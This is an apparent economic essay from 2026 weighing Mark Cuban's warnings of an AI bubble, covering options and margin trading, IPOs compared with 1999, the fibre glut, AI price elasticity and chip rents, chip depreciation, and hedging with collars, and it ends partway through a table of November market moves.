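A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. With a share at $100, someone might pay 50 cents for the right to buy it at $101 before the market closes that afternoon. If the share ends the day at $103, the option is worth $2, four times what it cost. If it ends at $101 or less, the buyer loses the whole 50 cents.

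These contracts made up more than half of trading in S&P 500 index options in 2025, up from roughly a fifth in 2021, according to Cboe, the exchange group that runs that market. A bet lasting a few hours is unlikely to depend on what AI companies will earn in 2030.

The comparison exaggerates the change in investors' behaviour, because same-day contracts only became available on every trading day in 2022, when Cboe added Tuesday and Thursday expiry dates. Many users of these contracts are professionals reducing a risk they already have. And an index option is a bet on 500 companies, even if the largest AI companies now account for much of the index.

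Buying same-day options is less likely than borrowing on margin to force an investor to sell, because the buyer can't lose more than the price of the option. These options affect share prices through the dealers who sell them. A dealer who has sold many call options buys shares as the price rises, to cover what it may owe, and sells them as the price falls, which makes both movements larger. When customers are mostly selling options to dealers, the dealers trade the other way and calm the market, so high options volume alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

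### What individual investors are doing

Cuban's July remark that ordinary people weren't buying in fits private AI companies better than the stock market. Buyside Digest's *Retail Investors Just Plowed $100 Billion Into Stocks*, a summary of an investing podcast, reports that individuals put more than $100 billion into US shares in a single month around October 2025, the largest amount on record. It also describes them as heavy users of options and leveraged funds. Higher share prices make a dollar record easier to set, and $100 billion is only about 0.15% of the S&P 500's value, but the record still shows that ordinary people were buying shares.

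Individuals' share of trading is hard to measure because public records of trades don't name the buyer. Researchers often estimate it from off-exchange trades, since brokers send many small customers' orders off-exchange. FINRA (2026) found that stock trading was still increasing and that a growing part of it was off-exchange. Large institutions also trade off-exchange, often to hide what they are doing, so the increase can't all be attributed to individuals.

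Surveys show a more cautious public. Charles Schwab's *The Way You Make Me Feel* (2026) compares consumers' expectations for share prices and unemployment, and finds optimism about the market but pessimism about the economy. In 2021 people were complacent about both. The brokerage finds more enthusiasm in investors' behavior, since money has kept flowing into share funds with few interruptions. Someone who expects job losses but buys shares anyway may be counting on reselling them at a higher price, or may expect AI to raise profits by replacing workers, which would make the two views consistent.

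### New listings compared with 1999

In July Cuban thought the lack of weak companies going public set this boom apart from the dot-com years. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who compiles the standard figures, counted 476 US listings in 1999. About three-quarters of the companies were losing money. Shares rose by an average of about 71% on their first day, so an investor who got them at $20 could typically sell them that evening for about $34. This gave people a reason to apply for shares in almost any company.

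The best-known listings of 2026 are very different. Anthropic alone raised about $94 billion, more than all 476 companies together raised in 1999, before adjusting for inflation. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months, while the typical technology company that listed in 1999 had yearly sales of about $12 million. Anthropic and SpaceX may turn out to be overpriced, but neither is the kind of weak company Cuban had in mind.

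Counting loss-making companies would group Anthropic with the failures of 1999 because it reported a net loss, even though nearly all of that loss was an accounting adjustment. The count can mislead in other years too. About four in five companies that listed in 2018 were losing money, many of them biotechnology firms with no product to sell yet, and no crash on the scale of 2000 followed. First-day gains are a better sign of a mania because they show how much more the public will pay for shares than was expected by the professionals who priced them.

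Evidence from two giant companies can't show whether weaker ones will follow them. In 1999 the danger came from hundreds of small companies, and in July 2026 Cuban himself was urging AI start-ups to go public. If they do, and their shares rise 50% or more on the first day, his main reason for saying that 2026 was unlike the dot-com boom will no longer hold.

### Whether heavy trading means prices are wrong

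Heavy trading may just mean that more people can take part. Trading on a phone costs little or nothing, and every purchase needs a seller who thinks the price is high enough. Buyside Digest notes that investors can now trade large amounts with little effect on the price, which should make it easier for anyone who thinks a share is overpriced to act on that view.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and earns money from trading, argues in *How to Spot a Market About to Peak or Rally Through 2029* that the growth of corporate profits in 2026 suggests the peak in share prices may not be close. Profits peaked as a share of GDP in early 1997, three years before share prices did, and again in mid-2006, more than a year before share prices peaked in 2007. Two earlier cases are weak evidence, and the argument fails if today's profits depend on AI spending that can't last.

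The objection is correct that none of these trading figures can show what AI shares are worth. The borrowing figures are better evidence of how far prices could fall once something else starts a decline. A margin call depends only on the share price and the size of the loan, so an investor can be right about a company's future and still have to sell its shares at a low price.

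## Checking whether AI will need the data centres being built

Heavy borrowing would be much less dangerous if customers filled the new data centres and paid well to use them, but Cuban doubts they will. In July 2026 he said some data centres would become pickleball courts. In April he had told the *Big Technology Podcast* that processing gets "faster, cheaper, and it's going to happen faster and quicker than people expect", according to Barchart's *Mark Cuban Says OpenAI Is 'Sh\*tting Away' Its Money on AI Infrastructure*. He concluded that much of the planned spending would never happen.

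His argument has four steps:

1. People will use AI about as much as the builders expect.
2. The compute that each piece of work takes will fall faster than the amount of work grows.
3. The world will therefore need less compute than the builders have planned for, and less electricity to run it.
4. Some data centres will stand partly empty, or earn too little rent to cover their cost.

If use grew tenfold while the compute needed for each task fell to a twentieth, half of today's data centres would be enough. If it fell only to a fifth, the world would need twice as many. Cuban could therefore be right even if AI becomes as popular as its keenest supporters hope. But use and compute per task aren't independent. Efficiency lowers prices, and people use more AI when it gets cheaper, so greater efficiency also creates more work for data centres.

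### What happened to the fibre

Cuban compares the data centres with the fibre-optic cable of the late 1990s. US telecommunications companies expected enormous demand and, by a widely quoted count that includes every strand in each cable, laid more than 80 million miles of fibre. WorldCom, which owned a large part of the internet's backbone, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, checked the available figures and found that traffic was doubling only about once a year.

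Each fibre could also carry more data. In the mid-1990s a long-distance fibre typically carried one stream at 2.5 gigabits per second. Engineers then found ways to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream. By 2001 suppliers were selling equipment for 80 streams of 10 gigabits per second each, 320 times as much. A company that ran short of capacity could replace the equipment at the two ends of a fibre and leave its spare fibres unused. Part of the glut therefore came from efficiency, as Cuban expects with AI, and the rest from bad forecasts.

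Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggested that less than 5% of fibre was in use. The price of capacity on busy routes fell by around 90% within a few years. Global Crossing, which had built cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. If 5% of fibre was in use, traffic that doubled every year would have taken more than four years to fill the rest, even if the equipment had stopped improving.

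The 5% figure overstates the waste, though. Most of the cost of laying a cable is digging the trench, so companies installed many more strands than they needed at first. Few companies would buy spare AI chips in the same way, because chips lose value even when unused.

A glut of AI chips would also look different from a glut of fibre. Dark fibre earns nothing until somebody buys the equipment to light it. An AI chip in a working data centre is ready to use and costs little to run compared with its purchase price, so in a glut most owners would cut their rents and keep the chips running. Data centres full of chips running at a loss are therefore more likely than the empty buildings that Cuban's joke brings to mind.

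### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The best evidence for Cuban's second step is *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year. The paper compares the lowest cost of reaching each score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

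For example, in January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions in a PhD-level science test, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

The fall in cost is so steep because it starts when the score was new. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

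Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Roodman and Bye say AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as compute. If they are comparing rates of exponential decline, the price of compute falls about 1.5-fold each year. Most of the 13-fold fall must then come from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins.

Profit margins matter because the estimate uses the prices that companies charge, and a price can fall without any gain in efficiency. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, and thought the estimated fall would be much less steep if it included those losses. Another reader objected that real work also involves failed attempts and people checking the results, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact.

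The biggest limitation for Cuban's purposes is that customers move on from last year's ability to better models, which can cost more. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. According to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in July 2026 at $50 per million tokens of output, twice the price of Opus 5. The price of Google's best model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a smaller model, by 80% five days after Fable 5 came out.

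### When cheaper AI needs more compute

Whether a price fall raises or lowers total spending depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Economists write it as *e*. If the price falls 13-fold, the amount bought rises by a factor of 13^e, and each unit costs a thirteenth of what it did:

new spending ÷ old spending = 13^e ÷ 13 = 13^(e − 1)

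At an elasticity of 1, the extra use offsets the lower price, so spending stays the same. Above 1, spending rises, which is called the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

The same formula gives the change in compute needed only if the whole price fall comes from efficiency, so that each task takes a thirteenth of the compute. If efficiency instead improves fourfold and the rest of the fall comes from companies accepting lower margins, then at an elasticity of 0.8 customers still buy 7.8 times as much and spend 40% less. Each task takes a quarter of the old compute, so the total compute needed nearly doubles (7.8 ÷ 4). Data centres could therefore be full while AI companies' revenue was falling.

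Demand also grows for reasons other than price, such as better models and new customers. That growth matters because compute capacity is growing too, and it rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The last column of the table shows how much demand would have to grow at unchanged prices to fill another 2.6-fold increase in capacity, if the 13-fold fall came entirely from efficiency.

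| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending and compute needed | Other growth needed to fill 2.6 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 0.28 times | 9.4 times |
| 0.8 | 7.8 times | 0.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 1.0 | 13 times | No change | 2.6 times |
| 1.2 | 22 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 47 times | 3.6 times | None |

The table exaggerates the stakes, because the average price that customers pay has fallen much less than 13-fold. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that customers of Ramp, a payments platform where companies pay for AI with corporate cards, used 11.1 times as many tokens while spending 4.7 times as much, apparently over the past year. The average price per token therefore fell by a factor of about 2.4. For a fall of that size, an elasticity of 0.8 lowers spending by only 16%, and one of 1.2 raises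 it by only 19%. Growth from better models and new customers could easily exceed either effect.

### Estimates of the elasticity

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It found short-run elasticities "just above one" and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of exactly one, a fall in price leaves total spending unchanged, while at 1.1, a 13-fold fall would raise it by 29%.

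They call the estimate preliminary, and it could be too low or too high. Companies need time to redesign their work around a cheaper tool, so the response to a price cut is probably larger over several years. But when one model's price falls, some of its new customers come from rival models, and an estimate that counts them will be too high for the whole market.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. Companies doing important work kept paying for expensive models, while hobbyists moved to cheap ones. It also found some signs of the Jevons paradox, with people using a model for many more tasks once it had become very cheap and fast.

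Tunguz, a venture capitalist, gets a far higher elasticity of 4.3 from the Ramp data. But he uses a price fall of 43%, while the growth in tokens and spending implies a fall of 58%, which would lower his answer to 2.8. He also attributes all the growth in use to lower prices. If better models and new customers would have tripled use anyway, the elasticity falls further, to 1.5. If they would have raised it fivefold, the elasticity is about 0.9, below the 1 needed for the Jevons paradox.

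He makes the same assumption about Anthropic. Its quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 cut the cost of a task in November 2025, and he takes this as a sign that elasticity is well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and some customers would have paid more for it.

Newer figures from OpenRouter are less encouraging for data centre builders. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, while the average price fell by 83%. Its measure of price elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% but spending hardly changed. Customers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed so much in six months, so the drop in measured elasticity probably reflects slower growth from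 other causes.

### Whether customers are using the new capacity

Spending on tokens was growing quickly until the summer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that by September the average price that firms on Ramp paid had fallen 41% in six months. By the end of November, growth in spending had slowed sharply, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

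Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model could now do much of the work. This would be expected if Cuban is right, and it is happening among the customers who know the technology best. If lighter users do the same as they gain experience, many more businesses could adopt AI without adding much to AI companies' revenue.

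Ramp's customers aren't typical of the whole market, however. Its card data exclude both the contracts that large companies sign directly with AI laboratories and sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half its revenue. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter.

The number of tokens processed is a poor guide to whether data centres will be profitable. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, which is about 18-fold growth a year, but prices have fallen almost as fast. Dubach (2026) uses these figures in *Jevons Paradox in AI* to argue that cheaper tokens alone won't pay for $560 billion of capital spending. A token from a small model also takes much less compute than one from a large model, so the 330-fold increase doesn't show how many chips are needed.

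### What chip rents show

The rent for a chip is more useful, because it is the price of the capacity itself. Tunguz found that neoclouds' rents rose by 48% over the past year. CoreWeave charged 30% to 50% more when customers renewed. Rents rose even as total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If efficiency had reduced the need for compute faster than use grew, rents would have fallen. The second step of Cuban's argument therefore didn't hold, at least over that year.

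Nebius, another neocloud, raised its prices twice in 2026. *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, by 赵, describes screenshots of Nebius's October price list that show increases of 17% to 21%. The list price of Nvidia's B300 chip rose from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour, which is about 56% above the price before the first increase in May. One investor who follows the company said it had auctioned some scarce chips for 15% to 20% above its previous top price, and that customers had already booked capacity for the first half of 2028.

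The builders describe the same shortage. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the demand it already has for 2028 "striking", and Jensen Huang said that cloud chips had sold out. Both were selling capacity, so their statements are weaker evidence than the rents. Spending by the largest buyers also suggests strong demand. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's rents rose by the same 48%, four times the spending would buy 2.7 times as much compute, roughly matching the growth in total capacity. As with much of the demand for chips, some of that money came from investors, so high rents don't prove that the final customers are paying enough.

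Phillips is wrong to infer from rising chip rents and falling token prices that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge, and that the gap is widening. Companies rent chips by the hour but sell text by the token, so if rents rise by 48% and token prices fall by 58%, a company keeps the same margin as long as each chip produces 3.5 times as many tokens an hour. Smaller models, reused answers and better software could plausibly achieve that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, well below its revenue of $17 billion.

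The shortage may have started to ease. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. This doesn't contradict Tunguz, because rents can still be well above last year's level if they began falling only a few weeks ago.

Besides efficiency, another possible cause is a US rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Some of the unsold servers may have lost their intended customers as a result. If rents keep falling after there are new customers for those servers, Cuban's explanation becomes more likely.

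Delayed building projects would also need careful interpretation, because a builder waiting for a power connection or facing local opposition may still have plenty of customers. Its delay would also keep existing data centres fuller. Cuban's warning would have much better support if a builder had its power and permits but couldn't find a tenant.

### What long contracts say about future rents

On 21 October Huang said a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion and can bring in about $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared this with data-centre companies' disclosed contracts and found that only very short ones pay that much.

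| Length of commitment | Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | $22 million to $50 million |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| 5 years | Nvidia with IREN | $18.2 million to $18.7 million |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.45 million |
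| 5 years | Microsoft with IREN | $9.7 million |

IREN and Nscale are neoclouds. Building a data centre costs between $8.6 million and $11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years, so the Microsoft contract might not cover it. A short contract at $40 million could pay for the whole data centre in little more than a year if the owner could keep renewing it.

Customers pay a rate of $40 million a year to rent for a few months but $18.5 million a year for five years, which suggests they expect rents to fall. If the rent started at $40 million a year and dropped by the same percentage every year, a five-year average of $18.5 million would imply a fall of about 40% a year. Rents for any particular chip normally fall as better ones come out, so this need not mean customers expect a glut. If compute gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, that alone would lower an existing chip's rent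 by about 35% a year.

The calculation is rough because owners accept less in return for five years of guaranteed income, and because the contracts date from different times. Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, before most of this year's increases. Still, the long contracts suggest that both sides expect the shortage to end and don't expect chips to become worthless.

### Agents and video

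Cuban has said that AI agents and video could prove him wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. At each step, the model usually rereads everything that has happened so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 2.55 million tokens over a 50-step task, compared with 2,000 for a single question as long as one step.

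Efficiency can cut much of the cost in the same example. The model can store its work on earlier text, and companies charge up to 90% less for tokens it has already processed. With the full discount, the 50-step task would cost about as much as 345,000 new tokens, which is 86% less than without the discount but still more than 170 times the cost of the single question.

Chip designers are making the same kind of progress. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute in general grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes chips' memory and their connections to other chips, which agents rely on heavily and which have improved faster than raw calculating speed. Rents rose anyway, so demand for running agents has probably been growing very fast.

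Demand for computing could grow much further if agents became more reliable. In November Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A company that can't trust an agent to finish a job has to keep a person in charge, which limits how many agents it can run. Better agents would remove that limit, though they might also use less computing per job by finishing in fewer steps.

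Generating video takes a lot of compute for the simpler reason that a minute of film at the usual 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, and the model has to make them consistent with one another. If people watched generated video for hours a day, as they now watch ordinary video, generating it could take an enormous amount of compute. It is much less clear how much they would pay to watch it, because many people are used to free video with advertisements.

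### How long the chips last

Efficiency affects chips and buildings differently. If better software lets every chip do more, the world needs fewer chips of all kinds. If a new chip does more work for the same electricity, the old chips lose value but the building and its power connection don't.

In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had just shortened the period from six years to five for some servers because AI was making equipment go out of date faster. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips had a useful life of two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers use periods of four to six years because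 the chips stay in service that long.

The dispute greatly affects profits. A company that buys $100 billion of chips records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year over six years, but $33.3 billion a year over three. If the chips last only three years, using the longer period would overstate the company's yearly profit by $16.7 billion, and it would have to write off the remaining $50 billion at once at the end of the third year.

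Current prices support Nvidia's position. Its H100 chip went on sale in 2022, and the October price list shows Nebius charging 17% more for it, at $4.50 an hour. Mallaby estimates that three-year-old chips sell for about half their original price, which is also what a six-year life would imply. But people will pay for almost any working chip during a shortage, so neither figure shows how long a chip would stay useful in a glut.

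A chip will probably be retired before it wears out. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its rent could fall by more than 90% and still cover the electricity, although the owner might never earn back the purchase price. Even when demand for AI is strong, an owner whose site is short of power has a reason to replace the chip sooner, because a newer one could earn more from the same electricity.

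Ageing wouldn't quickly remove a surplus of chips, either. If capacity had grown 2.6-fold every year, only about 2% of it would now be more than four years old. Builders that stopped ordering would still have nearly all of today's capacity a year later, and would have to wait for demand to catch up. That might not take long, since demand for compute has recently more than doubled in a year. In 2001, by contrast, the owners of fibre needed traffic to grow twentyfold.

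### What would remain useful

Servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Huang's August example was a $60 billion data centre with $40 billion of Nvidia equipment. If that equipment was expected to last six years but became worthless after three, the owner would lose the $20 billion it hadn't yet written off. It would still have most of the value of the building and the power connection, which last for decades.

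New chips may not fit an old building without expensive changes. A rack of Nvidia servers used about 40 kilowatts a few years ago, while a rack from its Blackwell line uses about 120 and needs liquid cooling. The power connection is easier to reuse, and valuable because a new one can take years to get. An owner with unwanted chips would usually do better to replace them, or sell the site to someone who will, than to convert it to another use. Small, older sites near cities are the most likely to become pickleball courts, because the land there is worth more than the power supply.

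## What an investor can do when the date of a crash is unknown

Cuban says he doesn't know when the bubble might burst, and better figures on borrowing or chip rents wouldn't give him a date. Suppose everyone learned that a share trading at $100 would drop to $50 on 1 March. Nobody would pay $100 for it on the last day of February, so its owners would try to sell a day earlier, others would try to sell before them, and the price would fall at once. A large fall can still be coming only while most buyers don't expect it, as R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* argues, or while each of them expects to sell before the others.

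### Greenspan's warning of December 1996

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a dinner speech on 5 December 1996, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" (Greenspan, 1996, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*). He didn't answer the question or say when prices might fall. Hardly anyone was talking about a dot-com bubble yet (Lichtenberg, 2026), but the market had already risen by more than 64% in two years. The S&P 500 lost 0.64% the day after the speech, according to *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* (Elfenbein, 2014), and then went on rising for more than three years.

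| Index | Day of the speech | Peak in March 2000 | Low in October 2002 | Low compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | 4% higher |
| Nasdaq Composite, which is mostly technology shares | 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 | 14% lower |

Someone who sold their S&P 500 shares that evening and bought short-term government debt would have earned more than 25% in interest by October 2002, compared with less than 20% from keeping the shares, including dividends. The seller came out ahead, but only after nearly six years. Elfenbein's figures, which include dividends, show that the whole US market gained 114% between the speech and the peak.

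People still disagree about whether Greenspan was right. Siegel (2006), in *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered*, argued that shares weren't overvalued in December 1996, because they returned well over the next ten years and overvalued shares would have returned little. His conclusion depends on the period measured. In March 2009, a little over twelve years after Greenspan's speech, the S&P 500 closed at 677, below its level at the time of the speech.

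R Street finds that the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, had tripled by the end of 1999 and was back at its starting level by September 2001. It concludes that Greenspan was about two years early and that the perfect date for his warning was the end of November 1998, which nobody could have known at the time.

### The cost of betting too early

The usual way to bet on a fall is to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it to the lender. If the price drops from $100 to $50, the short seller makes $50. If it rises to $300, the short seller loses $200, and the price could keep rising without limit.

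An investor who shorted $100 of the Nasdaq on the day of Greenspan's speech would have been down $288 at the peak and up $14 at the 2002 low. The same bet against the S&P 500 would have been down $105 at the peak and still down about $4 at the low, even though the index had fallen by half from its peak. Few people could have held on that long, because short sellers face margin calls as the price rises.

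*Options and the Bubble*, a study of trading at the height of the internet boom, found that the general public could use options to bet against internet shares cheaply. It is therefore more likely that the shares got so expensive because few sceptics were willing to risk betting too early than because they had no way to bet.

In *Why, Overpriced As I Think It Is, You Should NOT Short Yahoo*, Tobias (2000) drew on his own losses to warn readers on 20 January 2000 not to bet against Yahoo, although he thought the shares were far too expensive. Yahoo had reached its highest price earlier that month and went on to lose more than 90% of its value. His advice was sensible, but betting against Yahoo that week would have been unusually profitable.

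### How Cuban protected his Yahoo shares

Yahoo bought Broadcast.com with its own shares, so most of Cuban's fortune depended on Yahoo's share price. He couldn't sell right away because the deal included a lock-up, a period during which he had to keep the shares, according to Interactive Brokers.

By his own account, Cuban first had Goldman Sachs build an index of internet stocks, then bet against it. Presumably the bet was meant to offset his losses on Yahoo if internet stocks fell together. Internet stocks kept rising, and he lost tens of millions of dollars. His Yahoo shares may well have gained more than that over the same months, but he couldn't sell them to pay for the bet.

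Cuban and his business partner, Todd Wagner, then had Goldman Sachs arrange a collar, according to GuruFocus. In a collar, the owner of a share buys a put option, the right to sell the share at a floor price, and sells a call option, the right to buy it at a ceiling price. The money from the call pays for the put.

The commonly quoted terms of Cuban's Yahoo collar appear in investmentxyz's *Cuban's Collar* (2006), a blog post that gives no source for them. It lists 14.6 million shares trading at $95, a floor of $85, a ceiling of $205 and a life of three years. Interactive Brokers gives the same floor and ceiling and values his stake at $1.4 billion, which is consistent with that share count and price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Cuban Made More Money Hedging Yahoo Stock* (2026) reports that Yahoo fell from $118 to $8. These numbers are plausible but unconfirmed, since the first two accounts could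 share a source.

Under the terms investmentxyz gives, the floor guaranteed Cuban about $1.24 billion. Yahoo rose to $237 in January 2000, $32 above the ceiling, and for a while the collar looked as if it might cost him $470 million. By late 2002 the price had fallen to $13, and the shares alone would have been worth $190 million, so the collar had saved him about $1.05 billion.

The headline claim in 24/7 Wall St. that Cuban made more from the hedge than from the sale can't be right on these terms. A right to sell at $85 can never pay more than $85 a share, which is less than the shares were worth when he bought that right. Its payout also only replaced value the shares had lost.

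The collar cost Cuban no cash up front, but in effect he gave up interest for the chance to gain from a rise in Yahoo's shares up to $205. By investmentxyz's estimate, he could have earned about $200 million in interest over the three years if he had been able to sell the shares at the start. With a ceiling of $95, he would have received roughly the same amount for the call, but he couldn't have gained much from a rise.

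Goldman Sachs could take the other side of Cuban's collar without expecting Yahoo's shares to do well, because a bank that sells a collar normally also sells borrowed shares in the same company. If the price falls, the bank makes money on the borrowed shares and uses it to pay what it owes on the put. The loss of about $1 billion that Cuban avoided fell on the people who bought the shares the bank had borrowed and sold.

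### A collar on a $100 share

For example, an investor who owns a share trading at $100 might buy a put that sets a floor of $90 and sell a call that sets a ceiling of $130. Ignoring fees, if the share ends at $40, the investor uses the put and sells the share for $90. If it ends at $110, neither option is worth using, and the investor keeps a share worth $110. If it ends at $200, the buyer of the call takes the share for $130, so the investor misses $70 of the gain.

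The table shows how much an investor who starts with $100 has at the end. For the bet on a fall, the $100 is collateral for selling one share short.

| Choice | Share ends at $40 | Share ends at $110 | Share ends at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Sell half | $70 | $105 | $150 |
| Hold | $40 | $110 | $200 |
| Bet on a fall | $160 | $90 | $0 |
| Collar | $90 | $110 | $130 |

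Selling half the shares is close to Cuban's October advice to keep some money in cash. It protects the investor less than the collar if the price collapses, but keeps more of the gain if the price doubles. It also doesn't require a bank and has no expiry date.

### If the fall comes late or never

Suppose a $100 share climbs to $200 over three years and drops to $40 in the fourth. An investor who sold at the start and earned 5% interest a year has about $122, minus any tax on the sale, while one who held has $40. The main danger for the investor who sold is losing patience and buying back in near the top.

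The short seller's $100 is gone by the end of the third year, and the broker will have closed the bet or asked for more money well before then. A short seller who could keep adding money would eventually make $60.

The collar's result depends on when it expires. A three-year collar would give its owner $130 just before the fall. A one-year collar might expire with the share at $125. The owner would still have the share and would need a new collar, with a floor and ceiling based on that price. Collars also get more expensive after a scare, when many people want protection at once, so an investor who waits until then may have to accept a lower floor or ceiling.

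If the fall never happens and the share is still at $200 after four years, the holder has given up nothing. The collar has cost its owner $70 of gains, selling has cost about $78 after interest, and the short seller has lost everything.

Buying a put without owning the share is a safer way to bet on a fall than selling short, but the buyer has to keep paying. Suppose the right to sell at $100 costs $10 a year, and the share stays at $100 until it drops to $40. The buyer then receives $60, after spending $40 if the drop comes in the fourth year or $70 if it comes in the seventh.

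### Why many AI employees can't get a collar

In July Cuban said on *All-In* that employees of AI companies should look for collars on their shares. Many of them are in the position he was in during 1999. Anthropic was worth roughly $40 billion in 2024 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a $100,000 stake could have grown to more than $3 million, depending on how many new shares the company had issued. *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, 2026) reports that wealth advisers were hearing worries about a bubble in nearly every meeting with staff from the two companies, and that some clients were diversifying.

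OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so there are no listed options on them. A bank that arranged a private collar would normally protect itself by borrowing shares and selling them, but it would struggle to find any to borrow. Private companies also usually restrict what employees can do with their shares, and employees can't hedge shares they haven't yet earned.

A listing doesn't solve the problem right away. Lock-ups after a listing often last about six months and usually forbid hedging as well as selling, and many listed companies ban their staff from hedging at any time. In the US, Section 16(b) also requires directors and senior executives to hand over profits from buying and selling their company's shares within six months. Cleary Gottlieb (2015) describes a court ruling that treated a collar-like contract as the purchase of a put and the sale of a call. Section 16(b) applies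 even to people who did nothing wrong, but not to ordinary employees.

An employee who can't hedge their own company's shares may be able to sell some in a company-organised sale, or keep their other savings out of technology. They could also bet against other AI companies if their employer allows it, but Cuban lost tens of millions of dollars on a similar trade.

### What AI shares did from September to December 2026

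On 14 September, John Higgins of Capital Economics saw "plenty of signs" that AI was in the late stages of a bubble. His firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, and it forecast a fall of at least 20% in the S&P 500 that year (CBS News, *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*). The Nasdaq fell 1% the same day, but CBS News attributed the drop to AI executives' calls for slower development of the technology (*Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*).

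Even if the bubble had begun to deflate earlier, AI shares reached a record on 6 October, more than 500% above their level at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to figures from the analyst Jim Bianco in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Cuban's interview came out 20 days later. If 6 October was the peak, his best-known warning came slightly late, though he had been criticising parts of the boom since December 2025.

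Share prices were already slipping by the end of October. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after it reported slower growth in search revenue, and Amazon's fell 7% in a day. Hof (2026), in *On theCUBE Pod*, quotes the analyst Dave Vellante, who thought it was healthy for the bubble to deflate a little, but much larger falls followed.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Reasons in news reports |
|---|---|---|---|
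| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | Expensive borrowing, and election results that made limits on data centres more likely |
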